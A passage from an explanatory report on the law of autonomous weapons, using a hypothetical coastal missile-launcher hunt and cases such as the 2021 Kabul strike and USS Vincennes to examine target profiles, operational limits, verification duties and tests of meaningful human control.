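On the busy coast, with 5 launchers and 400 lorries, lorries made up 31 per cent of the loose profile's matches. If the launchers move to a quieter stretch with 40 lorries, and the officer moves the search area with them, false matches will fall from 2 to 0.2 on average, or 4 per cent of all matches. The strict profile had about the same share of false matches on the busy coast, but it missed one more launcher than the loose profile. With the limit of four strikes, the loose profile would destroy about 3.8 launchers and 0.1 lorries on the quieter stretch, compared with 2.9 and 1.1 on the busy coast.

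Shrinking the area alone would not have this effect. If the officer halved the original 200 square kilometres and the vehicles were evenly spread, the search area would contain 2.5 launchers and 200 lorries. The weapon would match one lorry on average instead of two, but lorries would still make up 31 per cent of its matches, and half the launchers would be out of reach. A reviewer who is told the size of the search area therefore still needs to know what vehicles were in it.

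A smaller area does make it easier to find that out. Article 36 (2016), in a background paper by Richard Moyes for UN talks, argues that when environments are equally complex, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less human control. This seems right for a given number of drones, but it may be too strong as a general rule, because a force with ten drones can watch a large area better than a force with one can watch a small area.

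The relevant area is where the weapon searches for targets, which may be much smaller than the area it can fly over. The officer could set the search to begin only after the weapon has crossed a crowded port.

### Places to avoid and people to keep out

The officer doesn't know where the launchers are, but she can find out where the petrol stations, clinics and markets are and forbid strikes around them. The excluded zones must extend farther than the blast and fragments can reach. They don't protect a bus on the open road, and they work only if the weapon calculates its own position correctly, which an enemy may be able to prevent with fake satellite signals. Launcher crews who notice that the car park behind the clinic is never struck will also start using it.

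Another approach is to keep civilians out of the search area. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, soldiers may lay certain landmines only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. Moyes points out in Article 36's paper on target profiles that fences decay and guards sometimes have to flee. He also worries that such measures make civilians responsible for staying away. The coast along the strait belongs to the enemy, so the task force cannot fence it, but it could search during a night curfew, when few lorries are moving.

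The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would rule out even the quiet stretch with its 40 lorries. The restriction would protect drivers far better than any calculation of false matches, but launcher crews could avoid autonomous attack by staying close to traffic. They would still be exposed to weapons that a person aims.

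### How long and how often

The 40 lorries are those in the area at one moment. If another 100 drive through every hour, the weapon's sensors will cover 90 lorries in half an hour and 240 in two hours. On average, the weapon would match 0.45 lorries in the shorter search and 1.2 in the longer one. If it found the launchers equally well in both, lorries would make up 9 per cent of its matches in the shorter search and 21 per cent in the longer one. However, the shorter search would probably find fewer launchers, because it would miss a crew that spent the first hour in a garage.

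Limiting the number of strikes works differently. The figures below are for the loose profile on the busy coast, again assuming that the weapon meets matching vehicles in random order and never misses.

| Strikes allowed | Launchers destroyed | Lorries destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Limiting the number of strikes reduces the total harm but hardly lowers the chance that any one strike goes wrong. More than a quarter of the strikes hit lorries whether the officer allows one strike or four.

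A limit of one strike can also prevent repeated mistakes if somebody checks the result before sending another weapon. False matches tend to cluster, so if the first strike hit a lorry with a folded crane instead of a launcher, there may be a dozen more such lorries in the area. But checking takes time, and the surviving launchers will probably scatter after the first explosion.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for including a numerical limit in a weapons treaty. Its definition of a cluster munition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet several other conditions, including that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. Moyes accepts that such figures are somewhat arbitrary. For autonomous weapons, he prefers a general duty on commanders to control the number and power of strikes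 so that they can still meet their legal obligations. Power matters because, if a launcher is in a queue of cars, a small charge that wrecks only the launcher does less harm than a large bomb, although it may leave the launcher repairable.

### How to stop it

The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where this is not feasible, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself. It also argues that the duty to take precautions may sometimes require a commander choosing between two autonomous weapons to use the one she can stop quickly.

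Stopping the weapon in the strait requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam or use to locate the sender. The officer therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon does if it loses the link. If it stops searching, the enemy can end the mission by jamming the link, but if it carries on, she can no longer control a weapon that is still armed. States faced a similar choice over sea mines in 1907 and agreed that unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

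### How an assessment ages

Suppose the officer activates the weapon at 13:00 over the quiet stretch. At 13:40 the police close the main road after an accident and divert its traffic through the search area, which soon holds 400 lorries. Lorries now make up 31 per cent of the matches she should expect, instead of 4 per cent. The weapon still works as it did in testing, but her calculation no longer describes the area. The lorries' share would also have risen, to 18 per cent, if traffic had stayed at its original level but four of the five launchers had driven away.

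An assessment made before force is used can go out of date, but the delay is usually short. A rifleman's judgement is about a second old when the bullet arrives. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the ICRC drew a similar contrast between unpredictable autonomous weapons and a bullet with its predictable path. By 14:20 the officer's judgement is 80 minutes old. If it relied on a drone's traffic count from 09:00, that information is more than five hours old, so limiting the weapon's active time does not by itself keep the assessment up to date.

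Parts of the assessment go out of date at different rates. The clinic will probably be in the same place next month, but within an hour rain can change what the heat sensor detects, and a launcher crew can surrender in seconds. The military advantage of a strike can also change. If the other side stops firing after losing three launchers, destroying a fourth may achieve very little. If the two governments agree a ceasefire, the commander will no longer want any strikes.

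Under the ICRC's approach, the officer must allow at activation for every relevant change she can reasonably foresee happening before the last possible strike. If the police divert traffic on most weekday afternoons, she should have based her calculation on 400 lorries. If a bridge in good condition collapsed without warning, her decision at 13:00 could still have been lawful. Moyes quotes a 2019 ICRC statement that sounds stricter. It says that planning assumptions must have "continuing validity" until the attack is carried out. The two are compatible if the first concerns whether the officer was at fault and the second when the mission has to stop.

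Requiring the officer to renew her decision during the mission can help keep it up to date. Maya Brehm, in a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy, argued that people must exercise active control over every individual attack, continuously or at frequent intervals. The weapon in the strait could stop searching every 20 minutes unless the officer confirms that it should continue. She could then notice the diverted traffic at 13:40 or 14:00, but only if somebody had counted it again.

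### Legal review of a new weapon

Other limits should come from lawyers and engineers long before the officer receives the weapon. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

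Reviewers first check whether any specific rule covers the weapon. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) explains that some rules ban a weapon completely, as with biological weapons, some depend on its design, as with lasers built to blind people permanently, and some restrict only certain uses. Armed forces may have incendiary bombs, for example, but a treaty forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military objective within a concentration of civilians. Reviewers then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

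For an autonomous weapon, the last question depends heavily on testing. According to the ICRC, the profile has to describe military objectives, the sensors have to detect what the profile requires, the software has to process the data reliably, and the munition has to hit what the weapon selected. Reviewers also have to be able to predict the result in the weapon's normal or expected use. If they cannot, the ICRC considers the weapon unlawful.

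Reviewers can then use the test results to set conditions of use. In the strait example, they might approve the loose profile only for areas with at most eight lorries per launcher, the ratio on the quiet stretch. This would exclude the busy coast, which has 80 per launcher. *New capabilities in warfare* recommends that lawyers help turn technical findings into instructions for operators. It also warns that secrecy can hinder this, since the details of a weapon's capability are often highly classified and shared with few people.

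The conditions depend on error rates estimated in tests, and a small test gives an uncertain estimate. Suppose the loose profile's error rate of 0.5 per cent for lorries comes from a trial with 200 lorries, one of which matched. The true rate could plausibly be almost 3 per cent. The weapon would then match about 1.1 lorries on average on the quiet stretch, and a fifth of its matches would be lorries. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.5 per cent, the testers would need to try about 600 lorries without a match. The test lorries would also have to resemble the ones on that coast. A 2008 report to the Pentagon, which *New capabilities in warfare* cites, found that target-recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable when deployed, partly because the laboratory data were unrealistically tidy. The technology has improved a great deal since, but testers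 can still use unrealistic data.

Even a careful weapons review cannot approve the strike at 14:20, because the reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and do not know about the road accident or who is standing next to the vehicle. An ordinary rifle would pass a review, but a soldier who uses it to shoot a civilian still breaks the law. Passing a review shows that a weapon can be used lawfully under certain conditions. The officer must still check that those conditions hold on the day and then apply the rules on attacks to this mission.

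If engineers change how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state has to review it again. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also calls for a new review if the change has a significant impact. The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient, because states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes, so two honest reviewers could approve the same weapon for very different missions. States ended their November 2026 conference without committing to binding rules that might settle the disagreement.

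### How much can one attack contain?

Moyes also objects to relying on reviews because the weapon under review can loosen the test. Reviewers measure it against rules that apply to each "attack", and those rules constrain it less if armed forces start to call longer and longer autonomous missions single attacks.

What counts as one attack also determines how often someone has to make a judgement. If the officer's two-hour search with four strikes is one attack, she makes one judgement. If each strike is a separate attack, four judgements seem to be required, but she is not asked to make one when any of the strikes occurs.

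Jonathan Kwik, a researcher on the law of war, has compared several ways of counting attacks. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, a summary of his article, describes an operation that contains 13 attacks if each shot counts as one and 8 if each target does. Counting each activation as one attack would allow a weapon to carry out many strikes on a single decision, while counting each shot could make autonomous weapons unusable. Kwik prefers to group strikes that are close together in time and space, which gives 5 attacks in his example. In the strait, two launchers hit within a minute of each other in the same quarry might count as one attack, and a third hit an hour later and 15 kilometres away would count as another.

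This fits the way soldiers usually talk about attacks, but it is awkward for the officer, who cannot know at 13:00 how the strikes will cluster. She could set the weapon to pause after each cluster until she allows it to continue. Kwik's method would then work as a limit on the mission as well as a way of counting afterwards.

Article 36 argues for keeping attacks small. Moyes accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but he argues that it needs some boundary in space, time or concept. Otherwise a commander could approve a whole campaign because its overall result looked acceptable, even if many of the strikes were unlawful. The danger to civilians is also easier to estimate when a judgement covers a narrower, more specific set of events. In his view, a person must make a new legal judgement before the weapon goes on to another attack.

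For the strait, this would probably mean that a human makes a new decision before each strike on a launcher in a different place. An officer who looked again after the first strike would notice the diverted traffic, but this would not protect the driver if the first match were a lorry. Moyes makes a stronger case that boundaries are necessary than for where they lie, and he says himself that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit. Some military lawyers reject his premise because they read Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis but not requiring a human to perform it.

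On the ICRC's view, the mission contains up to four attacks that all begin at activation, so the officer makes up to four judgements at 13:00. Every strike that the weapon might carry out must be lawful, so three lawful strikes cannot make up for an unlawful one. This standard distinguishes her judgements from a single judgement, which they may otherwise resemble because she has the same information for each.

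Taken literally, "any and all possible strikes" would rule out almost every mission near a road, because no weapon has an error rate of zero. The ICRC's troop-carrier example is less demanding because it concerns only civilian vehicles that could "reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. A 4 per cent share of lorries on the quiet stretch might not meet that description, and the ICRC gives no numerical threshold.

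### Weighing one strike or the whole mission

How an officer counts attacks can also change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose four of the launchers stand on empty ground and the fifth is beside a petrol station, where a strike would kill ten civilians. The weapon will destroy four of the five at random, so it has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the one by the petrol station, and the mission would kill eight civilians on average. That is two deaths for each launcher destroyed if the whole mission counts as one attack, but if each strike counts separately, one of them will probably kill ten civilians to destroy a single launcher. A commander could reasonably accept two deaths per launcher and consider ten excessive.

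Ten states have declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack "considered as a whole", in the words of Australia's declaration (reproduced in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database). The American law of war manual takes a similar view.

There is good reason for this view, since a feint that draws away enemy aircraft may gain nothing by itself, yet the main assault might fail without it. Likewise, destroying one launcher of a battery may matter little unless the others are destroyed too. But the declarations concern military advantage. They do not define where an attack ends or make every strike under one activation part of the same attack. If they did, two attacks would become one whenever a larger fuel tank let a weapon carry out both in a single activation. An officer who counts the advantage of the whole mission should also count all the civilians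 the mission is likely to kill.

The ICRC's narrower version of this view covers only concerted attacks with definite limits. Under it, the launcher beside the petrol station might be worth more as part of a battery than alone. But that one strike's contribution would have to justify the ten deaths, and the officer could not spread them over the other three strikes.

She can avoid the problem by excluding the petrol station from the search. That would leave four launchers on empty ground, so the weapon could still use all four strikes. The duty to take feasible precautions would probably require this exclusion under either way of counting. The dispute matters more when every launcher is near civilians and no choice of zones removes the danger.

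### A ship's gun and a loitering weapon

Many warships carry a close-in defence gun as a last protection against missiles. Once the crew switch it to automatic, its radar finds incoming missiles and the gun fires without further human action. It has much the same autonomy as the weapon in the strait, but the limits chosen for the strait would suit it badly. Six missiles could sink a ship whose gun was limited to four engagements, and a two-hour limit would be little use if the threat lasted all night.

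The gun needs less of this kind of restriction because it covers only a few kilometres around the ship, and little else at sea resembles a small object flying at the ship at high speed. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that simple, fixed profiles of munitions in the sky make it easier for operators to understand what might set off such weapons. The crew are also on board and can switch the gun off.

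A ship's crew mainly has to control when the gun may fire and which aircraft are nearby. During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, the gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of range.

A loitering weapon over land has few of these natural restrictions. It flies over roads used by both launchers and lorries, and it may strike long after anyone last considered the area. PAX similarly says that users of newer, more mobile systems may not know exactly where or when an attack will happen. The officer therefore has to set in her orders many of the limits that the sea and the short range already place on the gun.

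These differences come from the setting as much as from the machines. Moyes notes that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land, so an officer sending the loitering weapon after warships in open water could reasonably allow it a larger area. A crew whose ship is in harbour under an airport's approach path would have good reason to keep the gun's automatic mode off.

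## Verifying the target of a single engagement

Limits on area, time and strikes reduce the harm a weapon can do, but they do not show what the vehicle at 14:20 is. When people control each strike, they find this out through a sequence of checks. Suppose the task force has sent a remotely piloted drone instead of the autonomous weapon, with a crew at a control station and a headquarters that must approve any strike.

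### Dynamic targeting, step by step

Nobody planned a strike on this vehicle, so the staff use dynamic targeting, a shortened process for targets found or chosen too late for the planned process. Armed forces also use it to carry out some planned strikes, such as a prepared attack on a known launcher that has yet to appear. American doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's *AJP-3.9* adds "exploit" before "assess", which means using any opportunity the strike creates.

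In the find step, the drone's camera picks up a large vehicle on a coastal track. Under the latest public edition of the American manual, *JP 3-60*, staff may match the sighting to a target already in the plan, treat it as a new target that needs quick action, leave it to the planners if it can wait, or discard it. If they cannot tell what it is, they keep looking.

To fix the target, they turn more sensors on the vehicle and establish what and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long they have. A launcher that will drive off in ten minutes leaves less time for checks than one with a broken axle.

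Tracking keeps the vehicle under observation until the strike is over. If it enters a road tunnel and a similar vehicle comes out at the far end, the earlier identification may no longer apply, and the crew will probably have to fix the target again. NATO also uses this step to learn how nearby civilians move.

Most of the decisions come in the step called "target". Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, keep friendly forces clear and obtain approval. Boards did this over days for the quarry, but here a few people may have to do it in minutes. The crew then engage the target and must keep checking its identity as they do. Afterwards staff make a first assessment of the damage, which is generally too rough to justify a second strike unless the crew clearly missed.

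The steps can overlap. A drone that carries both a camera and missiles may find and fix a target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process. That saves time, but one camera may then supply all the evidence. Outsiders cannot check in detail how American units carry out the steps, because the services' joint manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

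Some engagements happen too quickly even for this process. NATO then leaves the decision to the people on the spot, who must follow the law and the rules of engagement. Its targeting procedures do not limit self-defence.

### Approval and positive identification

The commander authorized to approve the strike holds what NATO calls target engagement authority. For urgent targets, NATO wants this authority held at the lowest practical level, because a launcher could move while headquarters confer. Political considerations may still require a higher commander to keep it.

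Positive identification is the check that the object in view is the approved target. Suppose the air commander approves a strike on "the launcher at the track junction" at 14:26, and by 14:29 two large vehicles are at the junction. The approval covers one of them, and the crew have to know which. They may use the vehicle's appearance, its electronic signals or other physical characteristics. NATO requires "reasonable certainty" that an object with a known function and location is a valid military objective, and for urgent targets the commander sets the minimum evidence. In a town, the commander might require evidence from two independent sensors.

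Passing this check does not guarantee that the strike is lawful. Sari cites the targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof, who points out that positive identification may rest on a single source that does not reveal an object's legal status. An intercepted call might confirm that a lorry belongs to the battery's supply officer, but not whether it is carrying missiles or personal belongings.

### The four parts of verification

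Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari divides verification into four parts. If the possible target is a vehicle, the attacker gathers information about it and its surroundings, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the facts make the vehicle a military objective, and confirms that the vehicle about to be struck is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last part individuation.

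Each part can fail while the others succeed. In Belgrade in 1999, the Americans had reasonably classified an arms directorate as a military objective, but individuation failed and they bombed the Chinese embassy instead. At Minab, if the reports are right, the bombs hit the intended building, and the error was trusting an old database entry.

In planned targeting, the validation board makes the legal classification from a description in a folder, perhaps weeks before the strike. According to Sari, the duty to verify is complete only when positive identification connects that description to the object in front of the crew. In dynamic targeting, the same few people may do all four parts in quick succession.

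The duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the British delegation objected to a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, because this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation. New Zealand's manual lists factors that affect what is feasible, such as the available reconnaissance, the quality of the information already held and the risk to troops in getting more. A drone crew that has three hours of fuel and is watching a stationary launcher therefore has to look longer than soldiers under fire.

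### Why the duty concerns this vehicle

Sari bases his argument partly on the wording. Attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", and an attack not directed at a "specific" military objective is indiscriminate. Earlier drafts also referred to particular targets. According to a 1973 commentary on one draft, attackers had to identify the objective "in a given case".

Courts have taken a similar approach. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were there and found none. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, the judges looked at who was attacked in each incident and refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they occurred. By the same reasoning, good evidence that launchers are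 somewhere on the coast does not verify that the vehicle at 14:20 is one.

The duty to verify also continues after approval. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, attackers must keep reassessing a target until they strike, even after it is on an approved list. If the drone crew see at 14:29 that the "launcher" is unloading roof beams with a crane, the approval given at 14:26 does not excuse an attack.

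### How certain does the attacker have to be?

The Protocol sets no percentage, and states describe the required certainty in different ways. The table shows roughly how the standards that Sari collected would apply to the two target profiles on the busy coast. A match with the loose profile had a 69 per cent chance of being a launcher, compared with 95 per cent for the strict profile. No state has endorsed this use of its standard.

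| Standard | Loose profile, 69% | Strict profile, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987: seek more information even if doubt is slight | Look again | Look again |
| United Kingdom: hold fire if there is "substantial doubt" | Probably hold fire | Probably may strike |
| Norway: more likely than not | May strike | May strike |
| France and Spain: "reasonable certainty" | Probably hold fire | Probably may strike |
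| United States: honest belief in good faith, not speculation | Unclear | Probably may strike |

Military lawyers widely reject the 1987 standard as unrealistic. Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar argue that some doubt almost always remains when an enemy hides among civilians. The Norwegian standard, by contrast, seems uncomfortably permissive, because it appears to accept a strike with a 31 per cent chance of hitting a lorry. Other rules might still forbid the strike, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

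The Pentagon clarified the American standard in July 2023, after the dispute over NATO's 2021 doctrine, by revising its law of war manual. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates that the target is a military objective. This brings American practice closer to that of its allies, but it remains unsettled how much information is enough.

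Schmitt and Michael Schauss (2019) argue that the required certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and on the harm a mistake would cause, so they reject any fixed threshold. Sari agrees. Suppose a vehicle is 70 per cent likely to be a launcher. A reasonable commander might strike if it is raising what looks like a missile while a ferry with 300 passengers passes, but she should keep watching if it is parked and no ship is due until morning.

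This is persuasive, but with the ferry in range, a sliding scale might allow a strike on a vehicle that is only 40 per cent likely to be a launcher, and so is probably a lorry. It also gives an officer a reason to exaggerate the threat when the evidence is weak. A minimum such as Norway's could be combined with a flexible standard above it, but a reviewer would still have to judge how serious the threat had looked.

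### Can the officer finish before activation?

The officer activates the autonomous weapon at 13:00. In the ICRC's view, she must have assessed every possible strike by then. On the busy coast she cannot approve them all, because she should expect some lorries to match the target profile. Her verification is therefore inadequate at 13:00, even if the vehicle at 14:20 turns out to be a launcher.

Sari replies that no officer could complete the duty at 13:00, however careful she was. She can decide that launchers are military objectives, but there is not yet a particular vehicle to classify. If the weapon selects its own targets, it has to single out the vehicle itself. In his view, anyone who insists that only people may make legal assessments must therefore accept that no autonomous weapon can be used lawfully. The Israeli lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept this conclusion,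 but the ICRC and most states do not.

Sari would instead give up the claim that machines may never make such assessments. Article 57 places the duty on people who plan or decide on attacks, but he finds nothing in it that stops them from using a machine to carry out the steps. For the vehicle at 14:20, he would ask whether the weapon's check met the standard the law requires of a person.

For Sari, the duty to verify also requires people to take part, other things being equal, if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. Suppose the weapon has a working video link, the officer needs 30 seconds to check the target, and the vehicle will stay for ten minutes. By Sari's reasoning, the officer should probably look first, so his permissive theory is fairly strict in this case. If the launcher would fire within 15 seconds, he might allow the weapon to strike alone,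 provided it was reliable enough.

The Pentagon's law of war manual treats the rules on attacks as obligations of people, not of weapons. In its view, a weapon may make factual determinations, including whether to select and engage a target, but the law does not require it to make legal ones. The manual does not specify exactly when verification must be complete. On the most natural reading, the officer makes the legal judgement at 13:00 in good faith on the information available, and the match at 14:20 is a factual step in carrying it out. This reading, like the ICRC's position, leaves the legal judgement to the officer, but it does not require her to ensure that every possible strike is lawful. Sari doubts that fact and law separate so neatly, since matching a vehicle to a profile with a set level of confidence is itself part of verification.

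A defender of the ICRC has two good answers to Sari. The first is that the law requires only feasible steps, so an officer who cannot inspect a vehicle at 13:00 has not breached the duty by failing to inspect it. That answer alone would reward her for choosing a weapon that makes inspection impossible. The second answer avoids this result, because the ICRC also asks what would have been feasible with another weapon.

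Someone can also sometimes verify every possible target without seeing any of them. If the officer knows that the only vehicles in a closed stretch of desert are enemy launchers, any vehicle the weapon finds there will be a launcher. Sari could still point out that the weapon picks the individual vehicle, but the choice would matter little. His argument is much stronger on the coast, where the outcome depends on telling one launcher from 80 lorries.

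The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland argues that rules which refer to doubt seem to presuppose a human mind. Sari answers that a weapon can comply with the presumption of civilian status by not firing whenever its confidence score falls below a set level. That works only if the score reflects how likely the identification is to be correct. Recognition software can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data, and a lorry with an unusual crane might be such an object.

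If verification is incomplete at 13:00, other judgements are too. Nobody can weigh the civilian harm from a strike before knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit and what is next to it. Sari sees three options. The weapon could send its data to a person, which takes time. It could make the proportionality judgement itself, but lawyers almost universally agree that current systems cannot do this. Or it could abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option seems the most practical for the strait, though launchers parked beside houses would escape. Avoiding every civilian object would also be hard, since even an empty beach may have a fence or a parked car.

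### Two weapons, two divisions of the work

Weapons differ in how much of the verification is automated. Sari compares two configurations based on Israeli products. In both, people choose the category of target and the weapon finds targets in that category.

In the configuration based on the Harpy, people legally classify hostile radars and set how close a match must be. The weapon then gathers signals, assesses them and singles out the target. Its share of the work is modest because the signal it recognises is the feature that defines the category, and because it attacks as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to keep following one target among several.

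The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael. In standard use, the aircrew assign a target to each bomb, and software compares the camera's view with images of that type of target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns at unknown positions. It classifies the objects it detects, ranks the matches, divides the attack among them and tracks each target until impact.

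This gives the machine more to do and more ways to fail. It uses shapes and textures as proxies for military function, so its reliability depends on how well those features correspond to the function that matters legally. It can also lose its target between detection and impact and switch to a neighbouring vehicle.

The weapon in the strait is more like the design based on the SPICE-250, because it relies on physical features that a lorry can share. A Harpy sent against the battery's radar would not attack a lorry at 14:20, because a lorry emits no radar signal. It would not attack any of the launchers either, because the radar is on a separate vehicle.

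### Calling off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duty can apply even after a weapon has been fired. The operator of a laser-guided missile can sometimes steer it into empty ground during its last seconds, but an artillery shell can't be diverted in flight.

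On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircrew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at another part of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found no basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew had a little more time to understand the situation before releasing the second, and the committee's members disagreed about whether releasing it was reckless. They nevertheless recommended against investigating it.

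The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as is feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. So if nobody is watching the video from the weapon in the strait, and the officer has a screen and the time to watch it, she is probably breaching her duties.

If the enemy jams the link at 14:10, she can neither see the lorry nor stop the strike. She still has to use any other feasible means of stopping it, such as a relay aircraft that can pass on the order. She should also hold back a second weapon if she no longer knows what the first is doing. But if she has no other means, the duty to cancel will not help the driver at 14:20. His protection then depends on what people decided earlier, when they chose this weapon over one with a more robust link and settled how it should behave if the link was lost.

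A weapon can also break off an attack automatically. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy does so if the target radar stops transmitting before impact. Sari holds that a machine's response could carry out part of the human duty, but the ICRC denies that having such a feature is enough. The Harpy example supports some caution, because the loss of a radar signal only sometimes coincides with a legal reason to stop. The silent radar may still be a lawful target, and civilians may have arrived a minute earlier around a radar that is still transmitting.

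### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the evacuation of Kabul, a bomber from the regional branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

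General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, acknowledged the mistake on 17 September. US forces had received intelligence about another possible attack involving a white Corolla. American drones spotted Ahmadi's car near a building that analysts had linked to Islamic State, then followed the car for about eight hours. The team decided that his stops and the containers he loaded were consistent with preparations for a bombing.

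The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake caused by errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. People who expected a bomber had read ordinary events as signs of one, suspecting, for example, that a computer bag held explosives. The video also showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though visible to a viewer who knew to look.

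The team watched the same car for eight hours and hit the car they meant to hit, but they had wrongly connected it to the warning. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the description could fit many cars, just as a loose target profile could fit many objects on a busy coast, although here people were applying it. Tracking did not correct the mistake because it only confirmed that the team was still following the same car.

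The strike also shows the danger of a flexible standard of certainty. Another bombing at the airport could have killed many people, so the team had a strong reason to accept weaker evidence than usual. Fear of such an attack probably also made the evidence look stronger to them than it was. Said's recommended measures against confirmation bias included having people in the strike cell whose task is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. Someone with that task might have asked how many other white Corollas had passed the same building that morning. Said also recommended better sharing of information and closer checks for civilians.

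### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and radioed warnings. When they received no answer, Captain William Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

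Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing at about 380 knots, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. One operator had also linked it to a military identification code, probably because his equipment was still picking up a signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Officers checked the timetable of civilian flights but missed this one, which had left late.

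The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the incident, as crew members fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. It found that the captain had acted reasonably on the information he received.

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people relied on a machine's wrong classification. The system on *Vincennes* correctly measured the height of the climbing airliner, but the crew misreported it. The captain made a real decision, but he based it on those wrong reports, which undermines the claim that a human decision at the last step prevents errors. A fully automatic ship might still have shot down the airliner, because a climbing aircraft is not necessarily a civilian one.

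Giving people more time, the simplest remedy, is not enough to prevent these errors. The team in the Kabul case had eight hours and Rogers had less than four minutes, yet both groups found what they expected to find. In 1988, however, someone in the *Vincennes* control room called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged the warning but did not change his identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He had his own radar and was not in a gun battle, but he had no authority over the missiles on *Vincennes*.

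## Judging whether human control is sufficient

A person made the final decision aboard *Vincennes* and 290 people died, so a reviewer needs a better test than whether a human took part. Campaigners, governments and scholars have proposed several tests, which differ on which decisions people must control and how much those people must know. Four of the best-known would give different results for the weapon in the strait.

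### Control over each attack

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy, and wanted such control over every individual attack. In a memorandum for diplomats that November, it said that the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects, the purpose of the mission and why this object has been suggested as a target. The group also said that a human must take a positive action to start the attack and that the people responsible must be accountable for the result.

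Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really have control. They concluded that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that the user must have accurate information about the weapon, the setting and the intended outcome. They said people must also be able to act and intervene in time, and be accountable afterwards.

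The case for this test is that the law regulates attacks. If an informed person has judged each attack, that person has considered the people it might kill and can be asked to justify the attack. The test applies close to the level of the engagement, though one attack may include several strikes. It has little to do with the strategic aim, so a commander could fully control every attack in a campaign against the wrong category of target.

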